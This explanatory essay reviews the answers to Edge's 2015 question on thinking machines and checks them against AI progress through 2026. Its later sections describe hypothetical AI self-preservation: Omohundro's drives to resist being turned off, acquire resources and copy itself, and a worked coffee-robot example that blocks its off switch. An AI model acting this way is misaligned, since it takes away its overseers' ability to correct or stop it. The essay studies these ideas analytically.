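# Edge's 2015 question "What do you think about machines that think?" and how the answers have held up

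## The question of January 2015 and the people who answered it

Edge was an online magazine of science and ideas that the literary agent John Brockman ran from New York. Every year it put one question to a large circle of scientists, writers and artists, and in January 2015 the question was "What do you think about machines that think?" The magazine published 186 short essays in response. Some dealt with human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do, and some with superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Others were about jobs, law, consciousness or loneliness. The contributors put their views on record almost eight years before ChatGPT was released, when the AI systems now in daily use did not exist.

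### Edge and its annual question

Brockman came out of the New York art scene of the 1960s and later became the leading agent for science and technology writers, as BuzzFeed News recounted in 2019. By its own account, Edge began in 1996 as the web version of the Reality Club, an informal group that had met since 1981 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and investment banks, and whose members presented their work knowing that the others would attack it. The idea of an annual question goes back to 1971, when the artist James Lee Byars planned to lock the hundred most brilliant minds in the world in a room and have them ask each other the questions they were asking themselves. Seventy of the hundred people he telephoned hung up on him.

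Brockman had more success with email. Each year he sent one question to about 200 people, then posted all the answers and turned them into a book, according to the astrophysicist Mario Livio, in an article on the 2015 question that Edge excerpts. Earlier questions included "What is your dangerous idea?" (2006) and "What will change everything?" (2009). The series ended with Edge's *What Is the Last Question?* (2018), where Brockman wrote that he had run out of questions after twenty years. Some of the people he asked were also his clients. The psychologist Alison Gopnik disclosed this when she wrote about the 2015 round, and the biologist Jerry Coyne mentioned the same tie on his blog, Why Evolution Is True (2018). Edge's largest donor by far was Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Foundations associated with him gave $638,000 of the nearly $857,000 in donations that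 BuzzFeed News found in Edge's tax filings for 2001 to 2017.

Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) opens with a longer text that accompanied the question. In it, Brockman first set aside the 1980s philosophical debate over whether computers can "really" think, refer or be conscious. He wrote that this debate had led to new conversations about how people should deal with the forms of AI that many argue already exist. He cited warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence, the cosmologist Martin Rees on "Our Final Hour", and Stephen Hawking on the end of the human race.

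He then turned to the inner life of the machines, asking, "Do they want, do they expect civil rights? Do they have feelings?" He also wondered how an AI would have human beings governed, and whether people and AIs would extend their empathy to one another. He closed with a plea for seriousness, writing "Enough already with the science fiction and the movies" and naming *Blade Runner*, *Her* and *The Matrix* among others. He also proposed giving Alan Turing and the other pioneers a rest because, he said, everyone knew the history.

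Brockman mentioned existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) in the first paragraph of this text. An author who discussed the danger of superintelligence, even to dismiss it, may therefore have been responding to his framing rather than to a worry of their own. Brockman did not ask for a date, a probability or a definition of thinking.

### The months before

The framing had a recent precedent in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014. The book is about what happens when machines surpass humans in general intelligence. Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk made similar remarks that were widely reported. In November the computer scientist Jaron Lanier visited Brockman with those remarks on his mind and talked for an hour without interruption.

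Edge published the talk on 14 November. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) granted that pattern recognition and machine translation were useful but objected to what he called the mythology around them, the belief that such techniques are steps toward a superior form of life. He argued that this belief led people to trust recommendations nobody had checked and hid the human labor inside the systems. He cited translation software, which needed new examples every day from millions of human translators who were not paid for them. He also argued that the danger of killer drones lay in the drone itself, whoever or whatever steered it.

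Eighteen people commented on the piece, and sixteen of them later answered the January question. The exchange drew a quick rebuttal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) argued that some participants had misunderstood the standard case for AI risk and had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

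Hawking's best-known warning followed on 2 December. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported that an interviewer had asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which now included software that learned his habits and suggested his next word. Hawking said such primitive AI had been very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people, because it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and outpace slow biological evolution. Writers on AI use the term "intelligence explosion", or more popularly "the Singularity", for a rapid rise in machine ability that comes from machines designing better machines.

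From 2 to 5 January 2015, AI researchers met economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015) describes the meeting as the first conference of the Future of Life Institute, an organization founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The organizers kept the press out. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), one session covered how and when human-level AI might come, and another was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom and Musk among the speakers. Seven of the eleven members of the scientific organizing committee also wrote for Edge that month, among them Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the three founders of DeepMind. By mid-January, newspapers in Germany and Spain were printing selections from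 the Edge essays.

### What AI could do at the time

Most of the excitement was about deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it from the layer below, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes a result upward. The weights start out arbitrary, so the network's first answers are worthless. Training consists of showing the network an example, comparing its answer with the right one, and shifting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A procedure called backpropagation works out that direction. With enough repetition, the network gets good at the task.

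The method was about thirty years old, and the main change since then was in scale, though not everyone agreed that scale explained all the progress. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* excerpts several answers that touch on this. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, recalled that the neural networks of the 1980s could not reliably tell a scrawled 7 from a scrawled 5, and that researchers then said, correctly, that they needed much larger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands. The computer scientist Marti Hearst called recent progress in speech recognition "unthinkable 10 years ago" and attributed it largely to data, storage and fast networks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave more credit to new scientific ideas. His example was a program that could label a photograph, in English, as a baby with a stuffed toy, which was far better than specialists had expected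 five years earlier.

Two other systems were famous, and each was impressive within narrow limits. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had a program that learned to play old Atari video games from the screen image and the score.

In January 2015 nobody had built a language model in today's usual sense of the term. In the older sense, a language model is any program that predicts the next word of a text, and Hawking's new keyboard software did a modest version of this. Today the term usually means a deep-learning system trained on text to continue it, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The contributors had no example of a single program that could write an essay, fix a bug and explain a joke.

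### Who answered

Edge reports 186 responses totaling 131,500 words, or about 700 words each. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro mentions in his blog post *Edge Essay* (2015) that contributors did not see the other responses before submitting their own.

Edge itself reprints press items that give other totals, of 175, 180, "nearly 200" and 192 contributors. Most of the confusion comes from counting essays in some places and people in others. The list on the Edge page has 187 entries, of which 186 are essays. The other entry belongs to the artist Katinka Matson, whose picture of a dahlia heads the page. Four of the essays have two or three authors, so there are 191 essayists, or 192 contributors with Matson.

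Sorting the names on Edge's contributor page by job title gives a rough picture of who the contributors were. The page lists 191 names, including Matson but not the psychologist Tom Griffiths, and some of the titles date from after 2015. Many people could fit in two rows.

| Field | People |
|---|---|
| Psychology and brain science | 38 |
| Computing | 35 |
| Writing, journalism and publishing | 28 |
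| Social sciences and humanities | 26 |
| Physics and astronomy | 23 |
| Business, policy and other | 13 |
| Biology, medicine and earth science | 12 |
| Philosophy | 8 |
| Arts | 8 |

Fewer than one in five of the people who answered worked in computing. Even that figure is generous, because it relies on MIRI's 2015 list of the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers, a category that includes a computational neuroscientist and an economist who co-wrote one of the essays. Four of the 32 came from MIRI's own researchers and advisers. Few of the people who built the AI of the following decade contributed. DeepMind's founders did, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, did not.

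The answers can't show how common each view was among leading thinkers. A claim such as "most leading thinkers dismissed the danger", or its opposite, would need a proper survey. Brockman chose whom to ask, and if Livio's figure of about 200 is right, nearly everybody he asked replied, so the mix of views largely reflects his choices. BuzzFeed News found that 80% of the more than 900 contributors on Edge's site in 2019 were men. The selection probably also leaned toward unconventional answers. Edge says it looks for original minds and has no interest in received "wisdom", and people picked on that basis, writing for their peers, have some reason to avoid the obvious answer even when they believe it.

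The collection is better evidence of the range of positions that serious people were willing to sign in early 2015, and of the words they used. When several contributors who could not see each other's drafts make the same argument, that argument was evidently already circulating. This inference still needs some caution, because the contributors had not been isolated from one another. Sixteen had commented on Lanier's talk, sixteen (some of them the same people) appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico, and all had read the same prompt.

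### The book, its readers and three kinds of claim

The essays were published in October 2015 as a 541-page book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, many of them under new titles. An advance notice from the trade reviewer Kirkus, which appears on Edge's page for the book, praised the "lively essays" but wrongly said that every contributor regarded a thinking computer as possible and therefore inevitable. At least one of them, the neurobiologist Leo Chalupa, doubted that machines would ever manage abstract thought. MIRI recommended the book as a "quick-and-dirty tour of common ideas about smarter-than-human AI".

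The most useful review came in December from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who said he had read only a minority of the pieces and compared the experience to reading a poetry collection too fast. He admired the essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, but was disappointed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. Häggström complained that many writers call an intelligence explosion unlikely or impossible and that hardly any of them offer more than slogans in support. Dennett had opened by likening the Singularity to an urban legend, said that the alarm distracted people from a more pressing problem, and then written about that problem.

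The reviewer's complaint about a missing argument is fair. But Dennett's main point was about what people should worry about, and he could be right about that whether or not the Singularity is likely. The reviewer and Dennett were to some extent discussing different things, which happens easily with 700-word essays that mix several kinds of claim.

In the simplest kind of forecast, the author commits to something happening or not happening by a certain date, and readers can then check whether it did. Many predictions have no date beyond "soon" or "not for a long while", and readers can test these only as far as the author's other words make them specific.

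An argument has to be judged differently from a prediction, by whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Yudkowsky, for example, argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still want worthless things. Later events matter where they bear on a premise, but one well-behaved machine wouldn't refute his claim, because it is about what machines could be like. Nor is a bad argument any better if its conclusion happens to be true.

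A judgement of priorities, such as Dennett's, is a comparison of dangers, and it can be wrong even when every fact in it is correct. Testing it means asking how much harm each danger has since done or still threatens, whether early attention would have helped, and whether attention to one danger took attention away from the other.

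## Whether and how soon machines would think

The contributors' forecasts run from "never" to "fairly soon". They disagreed partly about the pace of technology and partly about the word "think", which some reserved for beings that feel and others applied to any system that could do the work. Both groups could claim to be right if a machine one day did all the work but felt nothing.

### Minds without bodies

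The author Noga Arikha told Edge that people have always modelled their minds on the machines of their day, from hydraulic pumps to computers. She thought the computer model made thinking look like something a brain could do in a vat. In her view, hormones and neurotransmitters shape how a brain works, emotions arise in the body and inform reasoning, and thinking is partly collective. Machines have no such bodies and no social lives. Arikha expected them to keep getting better at tasks, but did not believe anyone could replicate an embodied, emotional being.

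The psychologist June Gruber and the philosopher Raul Saucedo gave this position some empirical support. A hiker who meets a mountain lion might think about staying calm and wonder whether there is a second one, while also feeling afraid. Gruber and Saucedo cited recent work suggesting that the thoughts and the fear belong to one underlying process. If so, a computer's information processing resembles only part of human thinking. The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch (2015), in *Nano-Intentionality*, located the difference at a more basic level, in the ability of living matter to change its own detailed structure in response to events.

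The writer Maria Popova was more open. She argued that imagination requires an idea of how things ought to be, which depends on morality, and that morality requires a conscious inner life. She thought machines might develop these capacities, but that their ideals would not be human ones.

The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter (2015) gave the most categorical denial that machines would ever think, in *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?*. He pointed out that no computer can output french fries, because being french fried is a physical state of a potato and computers produce only information. Happiness, he argued, is likewise a physical state of a person. In his view, a mind responds to its surroundings by experiencing them, much as litmus paper responds to acid by changing color. He saw the mind as a spectrum from concentrated reasoning to pure feeling, and thought that a machine with only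 the reasoning end would have no mind.

Whether a machine that simulates thinking really thinks depends on whether thinking is more like frying or more like arithmetic. A simulated fryer does not cook a potato, but a computer that adds two numbers has really added them. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, likened thinking to arithmetic, treating beliefs as a kind of information and thinking as a kind of computation. Gelernter granted that computers can imitate important aspects of reasoning, so even a machine that outdid every living mathematician would not refute his argument. For the same reason, his argument does not help predict what machines will be able to do.

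Popova wrote that algorithms follow "if this, then that" and have no room for uncertainty, but this was already untrue of neural networks in 2015. In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, the electrical engineer Bart Kosko (2015) described how a trained network takes a picture and outputs the probability that it contains a given face.

### Possible, but a long way off

Pinker accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but gave two reasons not to expect one. He called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and said human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been. He also doubted that anyone would have a lasting technological or economic motive to build it. A device that predicts epidemics does not need to be able to attract a mate, he argued, and useful machines need not duplicate humans any more than the car had to duplicate the horse.

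His remark about pace has held up poorly. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Two months later OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), called the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is a method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan within fixed limits. The number of arithmetic steps in the method does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional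 solid. Pinker's joke about 15 to 25 years has held up better than he intended, because read literally it gives 2030 to 2040, which is still quite possible.

Pinker's economic argument was a more interesting mistake. He was right that nobody would pay to duplicate *Homo sapiens*, but he seems not to have considered that one general program, able to do many kinds of intellectual work, might itself be the product. In November 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure from a year earlier, with about 93% from data centers (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). That revenue is other companies' spending, so it shows that they have a strong motive to invest in AI, but it doesn't show whether they will get their money back.

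In a three-sentence answer, the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that he did not believe thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. He added that his thoughts on the question were irrelevant if he was wrong, and that the question itself was irrelevant if he was right. He gave no reasons for his belief, so there is little to examine.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Rodney Brooks argued that people see a machine perform one task and credit it with everything a person who performed that task could do. A chess program beats the world champion but cannot explain why a move is good, teach a pupil or recognize that it is playing a game. An image-labelling program that recognized a baby with a stuffed toy had no information about how a baby's body fits together. It might have given a grotesque collage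 of baby parts the same label, and it was useless for telling a robot where to hold the baby's bottle. Brooks thought that going from such performances to fears of runaway AI was like seeing better car engines and expecting warp drives.

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, was just as sceptical and more specific. He wrote that no machine could write an essay good enough for a freshman composition class, pass an eighth-grade science exam, or read everything on the Web about war and plan a decent campaign. He added that translation programs could not answer simple questions about what they had just translated. Language models now routinely write such essays, pass such exams and answer such questions. Whether they could plan a decent military campaign is harder to judge. Marcus saw no barrier in principle to thinking machines, so these examples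 were much of his evidence that such machines were far away.

Brooks's distinction has held up better than his examples. He has applied it to humanoid robots too. MIT News quotes him telling *Scientific American* that a good performance on one thing fools people into assuming a human's general competence. The warning is still fair, since a near-perfect benchmark score in mathematics doesn't show that a model could run a laboratory or look after a baby. But it applied more strongly when each feat came from a separate program that could do nothing else. When a single system does many kinds of work well, as today's models do, it is safer to infer some general competence from its performances.

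### From a generation to "fairly soon"

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, said that the "AI Winter", the long period of disappointment and thin funding, was over, but that human-level AI was not just around the corner. Many hard technical problems remained, and they thought solving them would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plentiful computing power and ideas from machine learning and neuroscience. If a generation is 20 to 30 years, that puts their forecast between 2035 and 2045. They saw a benefit in the wait, because it gave researchers time to work on safety and ethics.

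Nick Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, thought machines would probably overtake people one day, but that there was so little information about when that it was sensible to spread the probability widely over possible dates. That spread includes the next ten years, so some preparation cannot be put off. Max Tegmark made a similar point in the essay that Häggström quotes in his review. He wrote that most AI researchers at a recent conference had put the odds of human-level machines "during our lifetime" above 50%, and he thought it foolish to dismiss the possibility as science fiction.

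The Nobel laureate John Mather (2015), in *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, expected general AI "fairly soon". He knew of no law of nature against it, and he saw trillions of dollars going into electronic hardware and trillions more waiting for the winners. He answered the objection that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it by noting that 46 chromosomes direct the construction of a brain without understanding intelligence either. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, thought people need only keep producing better computers to reach it. Mather's "fairly soon" is too vague to score, but he named money as the driving force, and events since 2015 have supported him over Pinker on that point.

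### Scoring one forecast

In *The Odds On AI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2015) put the chance of AGI at about 1% within ten years and about 10% within thirty. He reasoned that evolution needed an enormous amount of information processing to produce human intelligence, and that an artificial version would need nearly as much, an amount that would stay out of reach for many decades.

The Brier rule is a common way to score such a forecast. The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

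- If AGI had not arrived by January 2025, Aguirre's score is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001.
- If it had arrived, his score is (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801, or about 0.98.

So he was either almost perfect or almost as wrong as possible, depending on what he meant by AGI. He defined it as an AI that can form abstract concepts from experience, reason and plan with them, and act on the results. A generous reader could say that the chatbots of January 2025 qualified, since they handled abstract concepts, drew up plans, and could write and run programs. A stricter reader would object that they took their concepts from text that people had written and learned little from their own actions afterwards. They also could not do anything like the full range of human intellectual work. The strict reading, on which he scores 0.0001, seems closer to his intention, since he was comparing AGI with the only known case of "technological-level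 intelligence", the human one.

Coefficient Giving reports an expert poll in which the median answer put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. On the strict reading, the 10% forecast scores 0.01, which is very good, though worse than Aguirre's score. One event that didn't happen can't show whether Aguirre's 1% or the poll's 10% was the better estimate.

Aguirre said he got his numbers by multiplying the chance that his own analysis was wrong by a probability closer to what AI experts believed. If that probability was the poll's 10%, his 1% implies that he gave himself roughly a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. He was sensible to allow for error, because the analysis does look weak now. Developers avoided repeating evolution's work by training their systems on text written by minds that evolution had already produced. His 10% forecast runs until January 2045 and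 will score 0.81 if AGI arrives before then.

### Who foresaw the route

Kosko was nearly right when he bet that the thinking machines of the future would be old algorithms on faster computers. He argued that the real advance in AI had been in computing power. Backpropagation dated from the 1980s or earlier, and a popular method for sorting data into clusters dated from the 1960s. He said both were special cases of a standard statistical procedure that raises a probability step by step until it reaches the nearest peak. He was right about backpropagation, which still trains the largest models.

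But he underestimated the role of new ideas. Brooks said researchers were trying to add "focus of attention" to deep learning, and warned that nobody knew how hard it would be or whether the approach was a dead end. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design built around attention, and it became the basis of today's language models. Most of the later progress came from scaling, but only after researchers had found a design that improved with scale.

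Two other contributors recognized that scale mattered but did not expect it to lead very far. Seth Lloyd credited larger computers and millions of examples with solving digit recognition, but called deep learning "conceptually shallow" in his Edge essay *Shallow Learning*. Marti Hearst (2015), in *eGaia*, expected pervasive automation long before a "stand-alone sentient brain", if anyone ever built one. In a passage that MIRI excerpts, she explained that language software was improving by mimicking what people do, without any breakthrough in understanding human cognition. She gave this as a reason to expect less, though it fairly describes how language models later came about.

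In *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*, the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2015) drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts. He recalled that researchers in the 1980s could simulate only a few hundred model neurons and did not know how much better networks would get as they grew. By 2015, networks had up to 12 layers and billions of connections, and they were beating the best rival methods in object recognition. He wrote that algorithms rarely scale this well, so such networks might soon solve even harder problems. He pointed to early successes in translation and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score or from winning and losing. Developers now train a network on text and then use reinforcement learning to improve it. Still, Sejnowski thought the methods of 2015 were far from general intelligence.

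Marcus considered the same route as one of three possibilities: faster machines, better learning algorithms or bigger data, and an understanding of what evolution built into the human brain. He chose the last, but so far the other two have produced nearly all the progress. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, argued that technologies grow exponentially until growth slows into an S-curve and the extreme hopes and fears disappear. He believed AI was going through this in 2015 and was already close to its limits. Growth may still level off, but he expected it far too early.

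The physicist Garrett Lisi made the best guess about cost. He told Edge that the first superintelligent machines would be expensive, use enormous amounts of electricity and have to earn money to survive. Nvidia's revenue gives an idea of the expense. None of the progress so far has required Lisi's fallback route, simulating a human brain by brute force.

### The intelligence explosion

Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would most likely be quicker than the step from the AI of 2015 to human level, whenever human-level AI arrived. This claim is weaker than the popular picture of an overnight takeoff, because it would still hold if human-level AI took thirty years and superintelligence took another twenty.

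People who expect the last step to be quick usually argue that machines could by then do the research. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis expected thinking machines to build smarter ones. The AI researcher Joscha Bach wrote, in a passage excerpted by MIRI, that AI would replace AI programmers, among many others, and could then perfect itself, though not instantly.

Häggström complained that people who dismiss this idea seldom argue against it, and this is true of the opening of Dennett's *The Singularity* (2015). The opening compares the story to an urban legend, which may explain why it spreads, but a true story could have the same features. Häggström named the economist Robin Hanson as the only notable exception, yet at least two of the Edge essays contain real arguments.

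In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms* (2015), Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Norvig thought this treated intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He had recently spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. (An hour at that speed equals about six weeks of nonstop human thought.) He added that for a wide class of computing problems, cleverness cannot make up for a lack of computing power.

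Norvig was right that intelligence has limits, but an intelligence explosion requires a machine that is good at improving AI, not one that can solve everything. Neither the Middle East nor the theory of hard computing problems shows how far AI design can go. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio made the more relevant objection that intelligence is a set of solutions to independent problems, which would mean that progress on one brings little progress on the rest.

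Thomas Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, asked what a machine would actually have to do. He rejected the image of a chain reaction that starts when enough AI collects in one place. An explosion would need a system that repeats four steps:

1. It runs experiments on the world, because reasoning alone rarely extends scientific knowledge.
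2. It discovers simplifying structures, meaning regularities that make otherwise intractable problems manageable.
3. It uses them to design and build new algorithms and computing devices.
4. It gives those new systems the autonomy and resources to do the same again.

Dietterich thought machines could already run experiments and design algorithms. He considered only the last step dangerous, in which a machine gives resources to the systems it has designed, and he knew of no machine that had done this. He wanted people to limit those resources.

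His list is still useful for sorting the evidence. The new method for linear programming is an example of an AI finding structure that people had missed and turning it into an algorithm. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) covers experiments, testing that one research skill in isolation on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

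It is less clear whether whole laboratories are moving faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that a major factor in the lab's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

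The two statements could both be true if further progress is getting harder, since AI could then contribute a great deal to each new model while progress stays on its old trend. But the October report should carry more weight for now because it came with measurements, while the interview remark was more general. Neither the report nor *TasteVal* describes a system that gives its own successors autonomy and resources. Nobody can time Bostrom's quick last step without agreeing when AI reached human level. He warned that the concept of human level might not make much sense for some kinds of AI, and it is hard to apply to a model that solves famous problems in mathematics but needs help with most code changes.

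## Whether capable machines would pursue harmful goals

Predicting what machines will be able to do is not enough to predict what they will do, because a machine that can do scientific research could use that ability to cure diseases or to make poisons. The Edge contributors who worried most argued that a machine could do enormous harm by very competently pursuing a goal people had given it, not that it would hate people. Their critics replied that engineers would notice and fix such a defect, as they do with other machines.

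### The case for worry

Stuart Russell told Edge that AI researchers have nearly always tried to build machines that make better decisions, which in the modern view means maximizing expected utility. A utility function defines an agent's goals by scoring outcomes. For each action, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Russell thought that researchers had made great progress on this calculation but had left the choice of utility function to others.

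In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) argued that even a very intelligent machine could not work out what is worth wanting from knowledge alone. David Hume had pointed out in 1739 that philosophers slip from saying how the world is to saying how it ought to be. In modern terms, Yudkowsky wrote, an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs do not. A mind that prefers a civilization of strange, mostly happy beings to a universe of paperclips must contain a step that ranks the first above the second, and a programmer could build another mind with that step reversed. The second mind would make paperclips, even though it could know just as much and plan just as well.

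Giving a machine a nearly correct goal can also end badly. In Yudkowsky's example, developers train a machine on pictures of happy, smiling people that are labeled as valuable. At first the machine has only ordinary ways to make people smile, so it does some good and the tests go well. Once it has much better technology, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces, which fit what it learned from the pictures. The goal was wrong from the start, but nobody could see the mistake while the machine was weak. He therefore thought developers might have to get the goal right the first time they build a machine smarter than themselves.

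Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, described "rational drives", now better known as instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any final goal. He wrote that most systems will do better at their goals if they prevent people from turning them off, acquire money and computing power, and copy themselves.

Aguirre was pessimistic for a different reason. He expected the first AGIs to be "insane" because researchers would assemble them from opaque components that barely worked together, whereas evolution has tested human minds over a very long time. He was also impatient with people who dismissed the danger because they were fairly sure of some other outcome. He pointed out that physicists would never have built the Large Hadron Collider if it had a 1% chance of making a black hole that swallowed the world.

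### A robot with an off switch

An example shows how an instrumental goal can arise. Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it can block the switch without losing points, delivery is certain and its expected score is 1. The robot therefore blocks the switch, although it has no fear of death and nobody programmed it to protect itself.

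Changes to what the robot values can reverse this choice:

| What the robot values | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered coffee only | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Coffee, with a penalty of 0.2 for blocking the switch | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Coffee, with a reward of 1 if someone switches it off | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee, but a delivery that someone tried to stop counts as −5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

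The penalty works only while it is larger than the chance of a shutdown. If that chance rose to 50%, the robot would score 0.5 by leaving the switch alone and 0.8 by blocking it. The penalty also covers only one action, so the robot could still gain by hiding from its owner. Omohundro wrote on his site, Self-Aware Systems, that simple proposals tend to produce the same kinds of behavior in a more complicated form. If the robot is instead rewarded for being off, a reward of exactly 1 makes it indifferent, and anything higher gives it a reason to get someone to press the switch.

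In the last row, the robot is unsure whether people always want the coffee. It assumes that a person who reaches for the switch has probably seen something it missed, such as a toddler in the way. It leaves the switch alone because that serves its own goal. But this works only as long as the robot trusts the person's judgement. If it became confident that people usually press the switch by mistake, it would go back to blocking them.

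### Table saws and constitutions

Pinker thought the fear of AI was confused, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argued that humans want to dominate because natural selection rewarded it, and that a designed machine has no such history. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, Pagel (2015) agreed and added that computers do not mind being switched off. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, the AI researcher Roger Schank (2015) imagined a household robot and asked why anyone would make it able to form a union with other robots. He argued that computers do not have the human needs that real servants have.

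These are good replies to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a lust for power. At least one contributor, Daniel Hillis, wrote that way, expecting thinking machines to be "ambitious, hungry for power" in a passage excerpted by MIRI. But the replies don't address the coffee robot, which has no feelings about being switched off either. Its behavior follows from ordinary planning, so Schank's question about why anyone would build in such a capability doesn't apply.

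Pinker and Yudkowsky share the premise that goals are separate from intelligence, so a brilliant machine need not want to rule people, but it also need not care about them. They disagree over whether the builders will choose the goals well enough and be able to correct them. Pinker expected builders to add safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors, and he expected slow progress to give them plenty of feedback. In Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, feedback from a weak machine misleads people about a strong one. A table saw is also easier to make safe because it does not look for ways around its guard.

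Norvig accepted that people get the wrong results if they specify the wrong desires, but he denied that this problem was special to AI. He wrote that the US Constitution specified the desires of its framers, and that correcting its error about slavery took more than 600,000 lives. He concluded that computers are tools and that people should design all their systems carefully. His example is less reassuring than he suggested, because it shows that people can build a bad goal into a powerful institution and need a war to remove it.

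Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, listed eight views that he thought were drowning out sober research:

1. Scaremongering, which sells advertising and puts gun-toting robots in every article.
2. "It's impossible", although brains are physical objects and no law of physics forbids better ones.
3. "It won't happen in our lifetime", which nobody knows.
4. "Machines can't control humans", although humans control tigers by being smarter.
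5. "Machines don't have goals", although programmers give goals to many AI systems.
6. "AI isn't intrinsically malevolent", which is true but beside the point. People who build a dam do not hate the ants whose hill is in the way.
7. "Humans deserve to be replaced", which he suggested trying on any parent.
8. "AI worriers don't understand how computers work", at which a roomful of AI researchers had laughed.

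Tegmark's sixth reply comes closest to answering Pinker, because it attributes the danger to conflicting goals rather than malice. But his replies are only a sentence or two each, and he doesn't address the claim that engineers would find the conflict in time.

A better objection to that claim concerns the builders' incentives. Bach (2015), in *The Age Of The New Machines*, agreed with Pinker that self-preservation and love of power come from primate evolution. He thought AI would, at least at first, take its motives from the companies and governments that used it, but that once general AI was feasible, every large organization would have to build and use it "or be threatened with extinction". Omohundro similarly expected arms races to push systems into use too early. The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery, in her Edge essay, predicted that people would remove a machine's built-in restraint because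 a machine without it would have an advantage. If they are right, competition may lead builders to release unsafe systems even if they have plenty of common sense about safety.

### The later exchange between Pinker and Russell

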